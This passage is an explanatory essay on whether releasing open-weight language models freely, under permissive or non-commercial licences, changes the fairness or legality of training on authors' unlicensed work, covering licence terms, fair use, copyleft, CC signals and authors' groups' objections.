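# Open-weight language models and the fairness of training on others' work: do free release, non-commercial limits or the model's presentation change the assessment?

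## What open weights are and what a licence on them can grant

An open-weight language model has weights that anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and together with the code that runs them, they make up the model. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama and V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To train a model, a developer copies huge quantities of books, articles and program code, and many of the people who wrote them gave no permission. Some developers then give the finished model away, often on terms that allow others to use it commercially.

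Authors and publishers have sued over the copying. *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), a brief from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used family of free licences, reports over 50 lawsuits in the United States alone. Whether giving the model away helps a developer, in law or in fairness, depends partly on what the developer copied, what it released and what it had the power to permit.

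### How copying turns into weights

Training begins with copying in the ordinary sense. A developer downloads web pages, scans or buys books, or obtains a collection someone else has assembled, and stores the files. Software makes further copies as it removes duplicates and junk, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives each token a number.

The model starts as a block of random numbers, called weights. A program feeds it a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program checks which token did come next in the author's text and computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 4.6 if p was 0.01 and about 0.7 if p was 0.5. For each weight, the program then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the penalty, and moves the weight a tiny step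 in that direction. After trillions of such predictions, the model also predicts well on text it wasn't trained on.

According to Creative Commons, trained weights mostly capture statistical information: the structure of language, basic facts about the world and how words relate to one another. Copyright does not cover facts or general ideas. The owner of Star Wars can stop someone selling their own version of it but cannot claim every story about people fighting in space. However, the weights also retain some passages, which a user can get the model to reproduce almost word for word. Creative Commons calls this memorisation "generally uncommon".

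Once training ends, the developer no longer needs the texts, and anyone can later adjust the model on a small new dataset without the original texts. So most of the copying that authors complain about is over before the developer decides whether to sell the model, keep it in-house or give it away. Anyone who thinks free release changes the assessment has to explain how a later act bears on an earlier one, or show that release was the purpose all along.

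### Hosted and downloadable models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models to themselves and sell access, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes. Customers send text to the company's servers, through a chat page or an API (a channel for requests from other software), and get text back without receiving a copy of the model.

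A customer who downloads a model receives its weights as a large file. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives that model's size as 816 billion parameters, another word for weights. At one byte each, they fill 816 gigabytes, and Meta reports that two high-end Apple desktop computers can run the model between them. Models this large have only recently become so easy to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a model half the size, needed at least eight data-centre processors costing about $200,000 in total. The paper argues more broadly that release is different from access, because free weights are useless to a person who cannot afford to run them.

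That is why many people who use a "free" model rent it from someone. Meta names seven platforms that offer Muse Spark Open through an API. DeepSeek releases its weights and also sells a hosted service. Its model card for V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) puts the weights and code under the MIT licence and the hosted service under separate terms. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on how Chinese developers are tightening their licences, reports that on 13 August 2026 the company posted new V4-Pro weights under MIT and announced that the hosted service's peak price would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens of output.

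A developer that hosts its model can also monitor users' requests, add a filter when the model starts reproducing text from a novel, or shut the model down. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this to the copies already on other people's machines. Reed Smith, a law firm that compared the copyright risks of hosting a model and publishing its weights, points out that anyone who downloads a model inherits whatever filters came with it and can accidentally remove them when adjusting it.

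### The range of release terms

"Open-weight" means only that a model's weights can be downloaded. The licence terms vary widely and have been changing from month to month.

Permissive licences, at the generous end, allow any use, including commercial use, on light conditions. SPDX's *MIT License*, which fits on half a page, lets anyone who obtains the software use, copy, modify, distribute and sell it, provided the copyright and permission notices stay attached. DeepSeek V4 is released on these terms. Apache 2.0 is longer and adds an express licence of the contributors' patents, but is otherwise similar in effect. Meta chose it for Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports. Both licences were written for source code, long before anyone distributed language models. The Linux Foundation therefore introduced a permissive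 licence in 2025 for everything a model release might contain, from weights to documentation and data. OpenMDW (2026), the project that maintains it, counted 48 models and model groups under it by the end of August 2026.

Some companies write licences for their own models that grant broad rights, with some exceptions. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) allows use, modification and redistribution free of charge, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Anyone who redistributes the model must display "Built with Llama".

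The licence that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, attached to its Kimi K3 model in 2026 opens almost exactly like the MIT licence, with permission "to deal in the Software without restriction", but then adds two conditions. A company that sells outsiders access to language models, and whose group revenue passes $20 million over any twelve months, needs a separate agreement before it makes any commercial use of K3. Very large products must also show the name "Kimi K3" on screen. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Willison (2026) traces the change from the previous model, K2, whose "modified MIT" licence added only the duty to display the name.

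The K3 threshold works oddly. Huxiu points out that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from reselling K3 owes nothing, while the threshold applies to a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue from the day it starts offering the model. Moonshot wants a share of what the big platforms earn, and Huxiu cites a Reuters report that it has asked for up to 30% of K3-related revenue. The licence doesn't require Moonshot to share any of that money with the people whose writing was used to train the model.

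Meta has since moved the same way. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the Muse Spark Open licence requires users to display "Built with Muse" and companies that earn over $20 million a month to get a separate licence. It also includes an acceptable use policy and terms that cover the model's outputs. He expects many people to ignore the licence.

An acceptable use policy is a list of things the user promises not to do. Such lists are the defining feature of the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), a family of licences that bind every later recipient to the same prohibitions. The BigScience research project released its BLOOM model under one in 2022. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits weapons development, the operation of critical infrastructure and the unlicensed practice of law or medicine, among other things. It also forbids users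 to generate anything that infringes a third party's rights. Users therefore make Meta a promise about infringement, but Meta makes them no such promise in its licence.

Non-commercial terms are rarer among the leading models than they once were. Huxiu reports that when the Chinese company MiniMax released M2.7 in April 2026, its licence barred all commercial use without written permission. Developers objected, and two months later MiniMax released M3 on looser terms, which require separate authorisation only for commercial products that bring in more than $20 million a year. Zhipu likewise restricted the first version of ChatGLM-6B to non-commercial research, but has released its recent GLM models under the MIT licence.

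All of these terms concern the weights, and a developer can publish weights while keeping the training data secret. In its card for V4, DeepSeek describes its data for pre-training, the first and largest stage, as public information from the internet and datasets licensed from third parties. For the later stage, it mentions question-and-answer pairs produced by its research team, a small portion of which may be based on what users typed. It names no particular website, book or dataset. The OSAI Index, a catalogue that rates the openness of AI models, found no datasheet for Llama 4. A few groups also release their training data and code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, reserves the term "open source" for such models and names OLMo from the research institute Ai2, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the community project Marin. But Mozilla's *The State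 of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases, none of which supplies the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

### The licence on the works and the licence on the model

An "openly licensed" model is one whose developer has licensed the weights to the public. Authors care about a different licence, which is the permission, if any, that the developer got from the owners of the training works. A developer might pay a publisher for that permission, or might rely on a public licence that an author had already attached to an essay or a piece of code.

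A licence to use a model's weights and a licence to train on the data are separate, and neither implies the other. A company can pay for every book it trains on and keep the weights private, or it can train on a pirated library and publish the weights under MIT. In the second case, the download page will look the same as if the books had been licensed. Reed Smith observes that even a published list of training data does not mean the data was licensed, and that the list may increase the legal risk by showing claimants where to look.

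A developer cannot make up for a missing permission by releasing the weights freely, because nobody can license what they do not own. Suppose a developer trained a model on a novel without asking the novelist, who still holds the copyright. A permissive licence roughly waives the developer's own claims against anyone who downloads the model, but the developer cannot waive the novelist's claims.

Company lawyers draft with this in mind. Meta licenses Llama 4 under "intellectual property or other rights owned by Meta embodied in the Llama Materials", which leaves out anything in the model that belongs to someone else. The agreement also disclaims any warranty of title or non-infringement, so Meta does not promise that the model is free of other people's claims. Users must cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over their use of the model. A user, such as a novelist who writes with Llama's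 help, loses the licence on the day they file a suit against anyone claiming that Llama infringes their own rights. Moonshot AI likewise offers K3 with no warranty of non-infringement. Reed Smith notes that many providers of hosted models, by contrast, agree to pay if a model's output gets the customer sued, usually on condition that the customer leaves the built-in filters on.

How much the gap costs the person who downloads depends on what is in the file. If the weights contain only statistical patterns, the novelist has no right in them for the developer to pass on, and the user needs nothing from the novelist unless an output copies the book. If they contain a recoverable copy of the novel, every download may copy it again, and the MIT licence is no answer to the novelist's claim. (Whether copyright covers the weights themselves, so that the developer has something to license in the first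 place, is a separate and unsettled point.)

MiniMax's licence for H3, a video model, excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. According to Huxiu, the company's head of developer relations attributed the American exclusion to a copyright suit by Hollywood studios.

### When the law excuses copying without permission

A developer who copies works without the authors' permission needs a legal justification, and the two most often raised are fair use and the exceptions for text and data mining.

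Fair use is an American defence. Courts apply it case by case, and section 107 of the US Copyright Act gives them four factors to weigh together:

1. The purpose and character of the use, which includes its commerciality (whether the user profits from the work without paying the customary price) and whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original.
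2. The nature of the copied work, where courts protect a novel more strongly than a table of facts.
3. How much of the work the user took, measured by importance as well as by length.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

A text and data mining exception is a statutory permission to copy works for automated analysis under stated conditions. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, unless the rightsholder has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Both articles apply only to works the miner has lawful access to. Creative Commons says Article 4 can cover AI training, but notes that people still dispute the scope of the exceptions and how an opt-out should work.

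### Three questions

A developer that releases its weights for free looks less like someone profiting from an author's work, which bears on the first fair-use factor. But free release may count against the developer under the fourth factor, because a free model that nobody can withdraw could reduce an author's sales more than an expensive one.

MiniMax's non-commercial terms for M2.7 restricted the people who downloaded the model. A court or legislature might care about those restrictions or about the separate question of whether MiniMax itself stood to gain from the training. Article 3, for instance, depends on who does the mining and for what purpose.

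Defenders of training often compare it to a person reading. If the comparison holds, training resembles something authors have never been able to forbid. Similar language appears in legal advice, where a Reed Smith note on legal risk describes weights to clients as "essentially the model's brain". How a model is presented to users is a separate matter from how training works, and developers sometimes set their own rules for it. Meta, for example, forbids Llama 4 users from passing off its output as the work of a human.

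## The view that free release repays authors and the public

Some people who think developers owe authors a debt also think a developer can pay it with the model itself. Most of them come from free software and free culture, movements in which people have long shared work on condition that others share in return. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. Published writing and code form a common stock. Millions of people built it up, each drawing on what was already there, and a language model depends on the whole far more than on any one work.
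2. Whoever draws heavily on a common stock owes something back to it.
3. The debt need not be paid in money. A developer can pay in kind, by adding something to the stock that everyone can use.
4. A model that all may use, study and change is a payment of that kind.
5. So a developer that releases its model on those terms has repaid what it took, and a developer that keeps its model to itself has not.

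The premises have a long history in free software. Copyleft requires adapted versions to carry the same free terms, to ensure what Bot Populi describes as a constant supply back to the "stock" of the digital commons. Creative Commons applied the idea to AI in 2025, when it wrote that releasing weights, code or datasets for others to build on "is a form of reciprocity". In *LLMs Must be of The Commons*, Rhea Myers, an artist who once worked for Creative Commons, goes further and argues that the models have to belong to the public. Myers sees this as a compromise that leaves everyone better off, with both free culture and open weights. Myers argues for it even though Myers doesn't think training infringes anyone's copyright, and tells authors who chose open licences that they knew the bargain they were making.

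The fifth step claims that closed developers have not met their obligation to authors and the public, and that open developers have fully met theirs. The second claim is much harder to defend, and a person can accept the first without it. The organisations that have tried to turn the argument into actual terms mostly ask for more than making a model available to download.

### What the Free Software Foundation asked of Anthropic

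The Free Software Foundation (FSF) publishes the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence for software. In March 2026 the FSF said that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about its founder, Richard Stallman, in which the foundation holds a copyright. In the statement, which Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes, the FSF urged Anthropic and other developers to give every user the complete training inputs and model, the training configuration settings and the source code of the accompanying software.

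"Threatens" is too strong a word for this. The FSF was not suing anyone. It described itself as a small organisation that has to pick its battles, and said what it would want if it ever joined a case like Bartz v. Anthropic and found its licence violated: "user freedom as compensation". (In Bartz, as Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* recounts, the court held that training on the books was fair use, and Anthropic settled the claims over pirated downloads for $1.5 billion.)

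The FSF had published the book under the GNU Free Documentation License, which lets anyone use it for any purpose without payment, so it could hardly complain of a lost licence fee. Its complaint has to rest on the licence's copyleft condition. A Slashdot reader made this point and added that a purely permissive licence would have given the FSF no basis for its demand.

The compensation would go to Anthropic's users, most of whom have never written anything Anthropic trained on. That makes much more sense if the debt is owed to a shared body of work than if it is owed to particular authors. The complete training inputs requested also include books by other people, which Anthropic could not lawfully give to every user just because the FSF was willing to share its own. An ordinary open-weight release, such as DeepSeek's V4, would fall well short of the request because it leaves out the training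 data.

### Software Heritage's terms for its archive

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that aims to preserve all publicly available source code, had set out its own terms in October 2023. In its statement on language models for code, Software Heritage (2023) called this code a digital commons and said that people were already building such models, so the question was how to build them and for whose benefit. It would consider working with developers that accepted three principles:

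- They must release the resulting models under a suitable open licence, with the documentation and tools needed to use them. Knowledge drawn from the archive should be "given back to humanity, rather than monopolized for private gain".
- They must identify the archive material in their initial training data fully and precisely, for example by publishing the identifier the archive assigns to each item. Anyone could then check whether a program was in the data, and credit its author when the model produced something similar.
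- Where possible, authors should have a way to exclude their code before training starts.

Only the first principle concerns repayment. The others give authors information and some control, which they would hardly need if releasing a model openly were enough to repay them in full.

Software Heritage presented StarCoder2, a code model from Hugging Face, ServiceNow and NVIDIA, as the first built on its archive and fully in line with the principles. This is good evidence that the terms are workable, at least for a specialised model whose makers already wanted to be open. The terms are harder to impose on other developers, because Software Heritage's archive is public and the principles are conditions for collaborating with it.

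Some people whose code is in the archive were unimpressed, including a free-software developer who posts as see shy jo. The developer wrote that the principles were not enough to respect programmers' work, and that the exclusion principle was too weak and looked like a fig leaf for extraction. An opt-out puts the burden on authors, who have to hear about the training run in time, and the phrase "where possible" leaves the model developer some room not to offer one.

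### CC signals

Creative Commons tried to build a more general tool, CC signals, which it announced in June 2025. The signals were meant to let the steward of a large collection attach machine-readable terms for AI use. The original proposal required credit in every case and let the steward add one of three further conditions. The developer could be required to support the steward with money or in kind, to support the wider ecosystem it was drawing on, or to make its AI system open by a standard such as the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

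This design improves on the bare reciprocity argument because the contributor chooses the form of repayment. A steward who wants money can ask for it, and a developer can't meet that request by publishing its weights.

The signals' weakness was enforcement. Creative Commons said that they would rely on willing developers, though it thought a signal might have legal force where the steward also held the copyright. It pointed to robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages they want crawlers to avoid, and which many crawler operators respected for years without any legal duty to do so. Critics doubted that voluntary compliance would be enough. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions About CC Signals* (2026) objected that the signals were only requests, although Creative Commons had described them as criteria developers "must meet".

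By then Creative Commons had reached much the same view. Its *Update on CC Signals* (April 2026) reported its community's conclusion that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power". Creative Commons had also considered rewriting its existing licences but decided against it, partly because they cover only copyright and related rights and are not meant to restrict anything else. A plan followed in May. Creative Commons now wants attribution to be a requirement, supports opt-outs that leave room for research and preservation, and is developing a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and similar bodies set enforceable conditions on bulk access to their collections. The plan mentions attribution and transparency as conditions such bodies might set, but not open release of the model.

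None of this is in force yet. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch that an alpha version would appear in November 2025. On 2 and 3 November 2026, Creative Commons met other open-knowledge organisations in Chicago to refine the first legal tool, and it now expects to release the alpha in early 2027.

### Whether copyleft already requires a free model

Some programmers think they don't need a new tool to make developers share, because the GPL already requires it. Anyone may run and change a GPL program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must license it under the GPL and supply the source code. If a model trained on GPL code counts as a modified version of that code, the same duties apply to the model. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) makes this argument cautiously, saying that a strong copyleft licence on the data "arguably"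 extends to the model, the training code and any new data.

*The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) found copyleft code in the training data of most of the popular code models it examined. Only InCoder's developers had tried to exclude it.

The most vivid example supporting the argument is *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, by a programmer posting as mjbommar. It describes training a model of 5 million parameters to memorise and reproduce the 1994 source code of the Linux kernel, which is under the GPL, and then publishing the weights under MIT. If that is legally valid, anyone can strip the GPL from a program by training a model to recite it. It is hard to believe a court would accept this, and mjbommar's point is that nobody should. But this model only reproduces one program. A general model that has learned from millions of programs and can recite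 parts of a few is much less obviously a "modified version" of any of them.

Another obstacle is that a licence condition binds only someone who needs the licence. If fair use or a text and data mining exception already allows the copying, the developer can train without accepting the GPL. Creative Commons says that, for the same reason, the conditions of its own licences do not apply to AI training in many cases. TechnoLlama's *Creative Commons and AI training* adds that those conditions apply only when someone shares or adapts a work, so an author has to show that the developer did one or the other.

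The GPL's duty to share also arises only when someone passes on a copy. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers passes on nothing, as another Slashdot reader pointed out about Anthropic. Read this way, copyleft would catch DeepSeek, which gives its weights away under MIT when it should have used the GPL, and would miss the companies that give away nothing. That is close to the opposite of what the reciprocity argument recommends. (The AGPL, a variant of the GPL, extends the duty to modified software that people use over a network, but much copyleft code is not under it.)

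Finally, a large model is trained on material under many licences, some of which contradict each other. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers* warns that a developer may have to share more than it is legally allowed to.

European law may let copyleft authors avoid the exceptions. A programmer could opt out of the EU's Article 4 exception and then allow training on condition that the model stays free. The developer would have to pass that condition on by contract to everyone who received the model. *Share Alike and ML*, a legal study of copyleft under EU law, identifies remaining difficulties, including tracing which works a developer used and deciding whether a trained model is an adaptation of them.

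Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, propose a Contextual Copyleft AI licence that would extend copyleft from training data to the models trained on it. They argue that it would give programmers more control, encourage open development and make it harder for companies to call a model open when it isn't. They also see a greater risk than with ordinary copyleft, because people can misuse a powerful open model directly, so they want the licence to operate alongside regulation of AI use.

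An explicit clause makes clear what the programmer wanted, but it can't create a right that copyright law doesn't give. An American developer with a good fair use defence could therefore ignore it. Myers, who wants the same outcome, thinks such restrictions are probably unenforceable and admits to having no better method.

### What Doe v. GitHub has decided

The courts have so far said little about any of this in the leading American case brought by open-source programmers. In 2022 a group of them sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, coding tools trained on public GitHub projects. Many of those projects allow reuse only if the author's name, copyright notice and licence stay attached. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes produced near-verbatim copies of their code without any of these.

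The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information" such as an author's name. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim. Judge Miller (2026) wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* that the programmers had shown enough risk of harm to sue, but that by their own account Copilot generates a new work that never had a notice rather than removing one from an existing copy. The court held that they had forfeited a second theory, about the "input" side of training, and declined to consider it.

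The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called it a big win for internet users and programmers, although the losing side were also programmers.

The complaint also contains two claims for breach of contract, which were not part of the appeal. By that stage it contained no claim of ordinary copyright infringement, so the court did not need to decide whether a model is a derivative of the code it was trained on. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* says there is no legal certainty about how copyleft duties pass from training data to a model's output, and the ruling does not resolve that uncertainty.

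### A programmer and a novelist

The law has not settled whether developers owe release, so a separate question is whether release would repay the people concerned. Suppose a developer trains a model on the work of two authors without asking either, and publishes the weights under the MIT licence. One is a programmer who released a code library under the GPL, and the other is a novelist who lives on his royalties.

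The programmer wanted anyone who built on her code and passed on the result to let others build on it too. She never wanted money, and the developer has come fairly close to doing what she wanted. She can download the model, adjust it for her own projects and give her version to anyone she likes, if she can get the hardware to run it.

She still has grounds for complaint. The MIT licence lets another company improve the model and keep the improvements secret, which she chose the GPL to prevent. If the developer hasn't published its data and training code, she can alter the model but can't rebuild it or see what went into it. She also goes uncredited. And she may never have wanted her code used for AI training. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a training dataset made only of public domain and openly licensed text, concedes that an open licence doesn't necessarily mean its author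 had that use in mind.

The novelist is in a different position because he sells copies of his book and never offered it to a common stock. Under the first premise, the book belongs to that stock without his consent. In return he gets a free download of the model, which he can't live on and which is also available to people who have never written anything and to anyone who wants to compete with him. The Anthropic settlement, by contrast, pays authors about $3,000 per work, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*, although that money is for pirated downloads and the settlement sets up no licensing scheme for the future.

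One objection is that releasing the weights more or less compensates programmers for the use of their work but does not compensate novelists at all. The developer has chosen a form of compensation that suits programmers and imposed it on novelists.

Defenders of release can reply that public access benefits authors too, since they are also members of the public. The novelist can use the model for research or to draft a letter to his publisher, and he lives in a society where students and small firms can use it without paying a large company for access. He also didn't invent his language or the conventions of his genre, and he probably learned his craft from other people's novels, so on this view he is asking to be paid in full for something he only partly made.

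The point about his own debts is the stronger part of this reply, but copyright already accounts for them. Anyone may use his ideas from the day he publishes, and the whole book enters the public domain when the copyright expires. An argument that he owes the public more than that, and owes it now, would need another premise.

Free release benefits the public, but that does not show that it repays the author. A public library benefits everyone in town, including novelists, and it still buys its books. In Britain, the state also pays authors a small sum each time a library lends one of their books.

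A defender might add that one novel among millions contributes almost nothing to a model, so the novelist is owed almost nothing. That may well be true, and working out the novelist's share may cost more than paying it. But both points concern how much is owed and how hard it is to collect, so they would apply equally to a company that never released its model.

CC signals, as first proposed, would have served the two authors better if the stewards of their work had followed their wishes. The steward of the programmer's collection could have asked for credit and an open model, and the steward of the novelist's for credit and a direct contribution. Creative Commons warned, however, against treating such contributions as a business model or a reliable way to recover costs.

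Reciprocity does support preferring open models to closed ones once the copying has happened. The programmer has good reason to share that preference, but the novelist may not, because a company that sells access has revenue from which to pay him and can stop its model from reproducing his book.

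## The view that free release does not excuse unlicensed training

Groups that represent authors and publishers do not think a model deserves more lenient treatment because it was released for free. The Copyright Alliance (2023), an American group that represents both, told the US Copyright Office that open-source models should be treated like any others and that it would probably oppose a law exempting them.

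Most of these groups' filings are aimed at large companies and contain little about free release. The fullest argument that free release does not excuse unlicensed training is in Atkinson (2025), *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*. It draws on public material about Ai2, the institute behind the OLMo models, where Atkinson was an in-house lawyer until January 2025. He supports open-source development in principle but objects to the idea that openness can make conduct legal or ethical when it would otherwise be neither.

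### Consent, whatever the price

The Authors Guild (2025), which has over 17,000 professional writers as members, said in comments to the White House that training without permission takes away an author's right to decide who uses the work and how. On this view, the developer wrongs the author by not asking, whatever it later charges for the model.

Science fiction writers are a good test of whether consent is a separate issue from money. TorrentFreak (2023) reports that many members of their American association publish short stories online for free because they think people should be able to read regardless of ability to pay. The association still objects to AI training on those stories. Since these writers do not charge readers for the stories, making a model free does not address their objection.

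The Authors Guild goes further than copyright law. In a statement on publishers' deals with AI companies, the Guild calls it "grossly unfair and unethical" to train on any writer's work without the writer's permission, even when a magazine or newspaper owns the copyright.

The composer Ed Newton-Rex also separates the moral question from the legal one. In November 2023 he resigned from Stability AI, which is known for releasing the weights of its image models. In the statement that Willison (2023) quotes, he argues that training is not fair use, and then that it is wrong regardless of fair use. But he describes the wrong as something done by "companies worth billions of dollars", whose models then compete with the works they were trained on. A non-profit that gives its model away is not such a company, though its model could still compete with the works used to train it. A year after his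 resignation, more than 10,000 creators and institutions signed a joint statement against unlicensed training, which Penguin Random House's *PRH Joins Worldwide Coalition Condemning Unlicensed Use of Creative Works* (2024) quotes. The statement makes no exception for free models, but its objection is also based on the threat to livelihoods.

The best reply is that authors have never had the right to refuse every use of a published work. A critic can quote a novel in a hostile review without permission. Creative Commons says that copying for training is not inherently infringing, and that whether it infringes varies by country. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs* points out that if training is fair use, American developers need no permission.

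The Guild says AI companies need not license every piece of text on the open internet, because people mostly don't write social media posts, user comments and corporate web pages for money. This concession is sensible, but if consent mattered for its own sake, a commenter's permission would count as much as a novelist's. The Guild seems to be making the narrower claim that developers need consent where a writer's living depends on control of the work. That claim is easier to defend, but it depends on what training does to the writer's market.

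Judge Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, is now considering whether American law requires consent. In September 2026 the parties to the combined lawsuits against OpenAI asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The Copyright Alliance, the News/Media Alliance and the Association of American Publishers back the plaintiffs. The American Library Association and the Authors Alliance, another writers' organisation, back OpenAI, so authors' groups are divided.

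### A gift of other people's work

Giving away what belongs to someone else is not generous. Atkinson's clearest example is Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 pirated books. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, supported it, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted a link to it. Anyone could get the books for free, but this did not help their authors, who would probably have lost fewer sales to a pirate who charged.

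Atkinson applies the same reasoning to models, where it is less convincing. The developer adds a great deal to a model, including the computing and the engineering. Unless the weights hold recoverable copies of books, a developer that releases the model is giving away something largely its own, though made in a way the books' authors object to. They may still be right to object, but the comparison with stolen goods fits Books3 much better than Llama.

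Defenders of free release say it is valuable because outsiders can inspect an open model. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises submissions to an American government inquiry, including one from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which said that widely available weights may encourage independent evaluation. Atkinson accepts much of this, noting that researchers can study an open model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on it without worrying that its owner has changed it. Authors have also benefited, because researchers used Llama's public weights to measure how much of *Harry Potter* the model had retained. James Grimmelmann, a law professor whom Atkinson cites as an opponent on this point, calls sharing weights "a kind of public service" and can imagine judges being less sceptical of Meta because of it.

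Inspection has limits, though, because most developers of open-weight models keep their training data secret. An author can test a model for traces of her book but can't check whether the training data includes it. Atkinson adds that Ai2 could serve science just as well under a licence limited to non-commercial research. The value of inspection is a reason to give researchers access to the model, but not a reason to give it to a bank or an advertising agency.

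### What a permissive licence lets other companies do

Suppose a non-profit trains a model on authors' work without asking them, earns nothing from it, and publishes the weights under Apache 2.0. Any company may then build a product on the model and sell it. The non-profit's choice not to profit does not protect the authors, because its license allows everyone else to profit.

Atkinson thinks this turns legal allowances for research into a loophole, because a company that couldn't lawfully gather the data itself can wait for a research institute to do it, then download the results. The News/Media Alliance (2023), which represents newspaper and magazine publishers, calls the commercial use of non-profit datasets "a form of data laundering". Atkinson counts 30 uses of the word "research" in Ai2's submission to the Copyright Office, although Ai2's licences allow any use. He also argues that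 interest in science doesn't explain Llama's more than one billion downloads.

He would protect research through a narrow safe harbour with four conditions. The developer must be a non-profit, its main purpose must be scientific research rather than product development, it must release everything under non-commercial and share-alike terms, and it must limit access to verified researchers affiliated with non-profit institutions. DeepSeek and Meta would fail the first condition, and Ai2's permissive releases would fail the third.

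The usual answer is that free release prevents one firm from keeping the gain. New America's Open Technology Institute said in another submission collected by the Open Source Initiative that open models could help offset the concentration of power in a few companies. A strict consent rule might increase that concentration. Techdirt's article calls finding and asking millions of rightsholders daunting for the richest companies and impossible for their smaller competitors. Mullin (2026), in *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible*, expects even a duty to keep records to benefit the largest companies. The bill would make developers list the registered works they train on, but the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against.

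The Authors Guild disputes that licences are hard to get or expensive. It names Wiley, Taylor & Francis, HarperCollins and several university presses among publishers with announced AI deals, and it wants Congress to make clear that authors may bargain through collective bodies without breaking antitrust law. It also says that licensing books and journalism would cost a tiny amount compared with what AI companies spend on data centres and electricity. That comparison is persuasive about Meta, but less so about a university group, whose spending on data centres may also be tiny.

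Free release spreads the gain from a model among many companies, which matters to anyone worried about monopoly and to an author who mainly resents subsidising a trillion-dollar company. It does much less for an author who wanted to be asked or paid. Hundreds of companies now profit from the model trained on her book, though most of them never copied it. Atkinson doubts even the monopoly argument, because he thinks open models have not weakened the dominant companies.

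### Copies that nobody can recall

If a court rules against a developer two years after it released a model, the court can award damages and order the developer to stop distributing the weights. But it can't easily stop people from using copies they have already downloaded, or altered versions that others have made and shared. Similarly, if an author objects after the release, the developer can leave her book out of its next model, but the old one stays in circulation.

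Under American law, Atkinson explains, a company that hosts a model must act once it knows that users are getting infringing text, or risk liability for contributing to the infringement. A developer that has published its weights can no longer do this. Atkinson argues that the developer should not escape liability by giving up control, and that releasing a model while knowing it is likely to infringe should be enough for liability. Even then, a user who loses one infringing model can switch to another, so Atkinson compares enforcement to fighting the Hydra. Moody (2026), a long-standing critic of copyright law, makes a related point from the other side of the debate in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*.

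One reply is that hosted models are hard to correct too. The Copyright Alliance reported in 2023 that experts disagreed about whether a model can "unlearn" a particular work, and that retraining from scratch would be expensive. It concluded that developers should get licences before they start training. The permanence of open models also helps researchers, who can rerun old experiments on them long after a company would have withdrawn a commercial model.

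Both points are fair, but a company can at least switch off a hosted model. In this respect, free release leaves the author worse off than a closed model would. The problem is also the easiest of these to avoid, because a developer unsure of its rights can withhold the weights.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (October 2026) describes two versions of a small model for medical research. One had its final training on a full set of articles, including 1,226 with restrictive licences or none. The developer found no settled answer on whether an open licence could cover the resulting weights, so kept that version private. The public version had its final training only on permissively licensed articles. Both versions still build on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, so this caution applies only to the final training. The Apache licence on the base model covers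 its weights, not the text that Alibaba trained it on.

### Models trained only on openly licensed text

These arguments would matter less if developers had no alternative to unlicensed training. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) reports the warning that nobody could practically license text in the volume and variety that leading models need. Publishers reject this. The News/Media Alliance said in 2023 that developers can do without unauthorised works, but its examples of models built entirely without them, such as Adobe's Firefly, made images or music. According to The Trichordist's *You don't need to train on novels and pop songs*, Newton-Rex makes the narrower claim that AI can help science without them. The Authors Guild says that books are as essential to a competitive language model as data centres. It argues that companies should buy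 both, but its claim also weakens the case that developers could manage without books.

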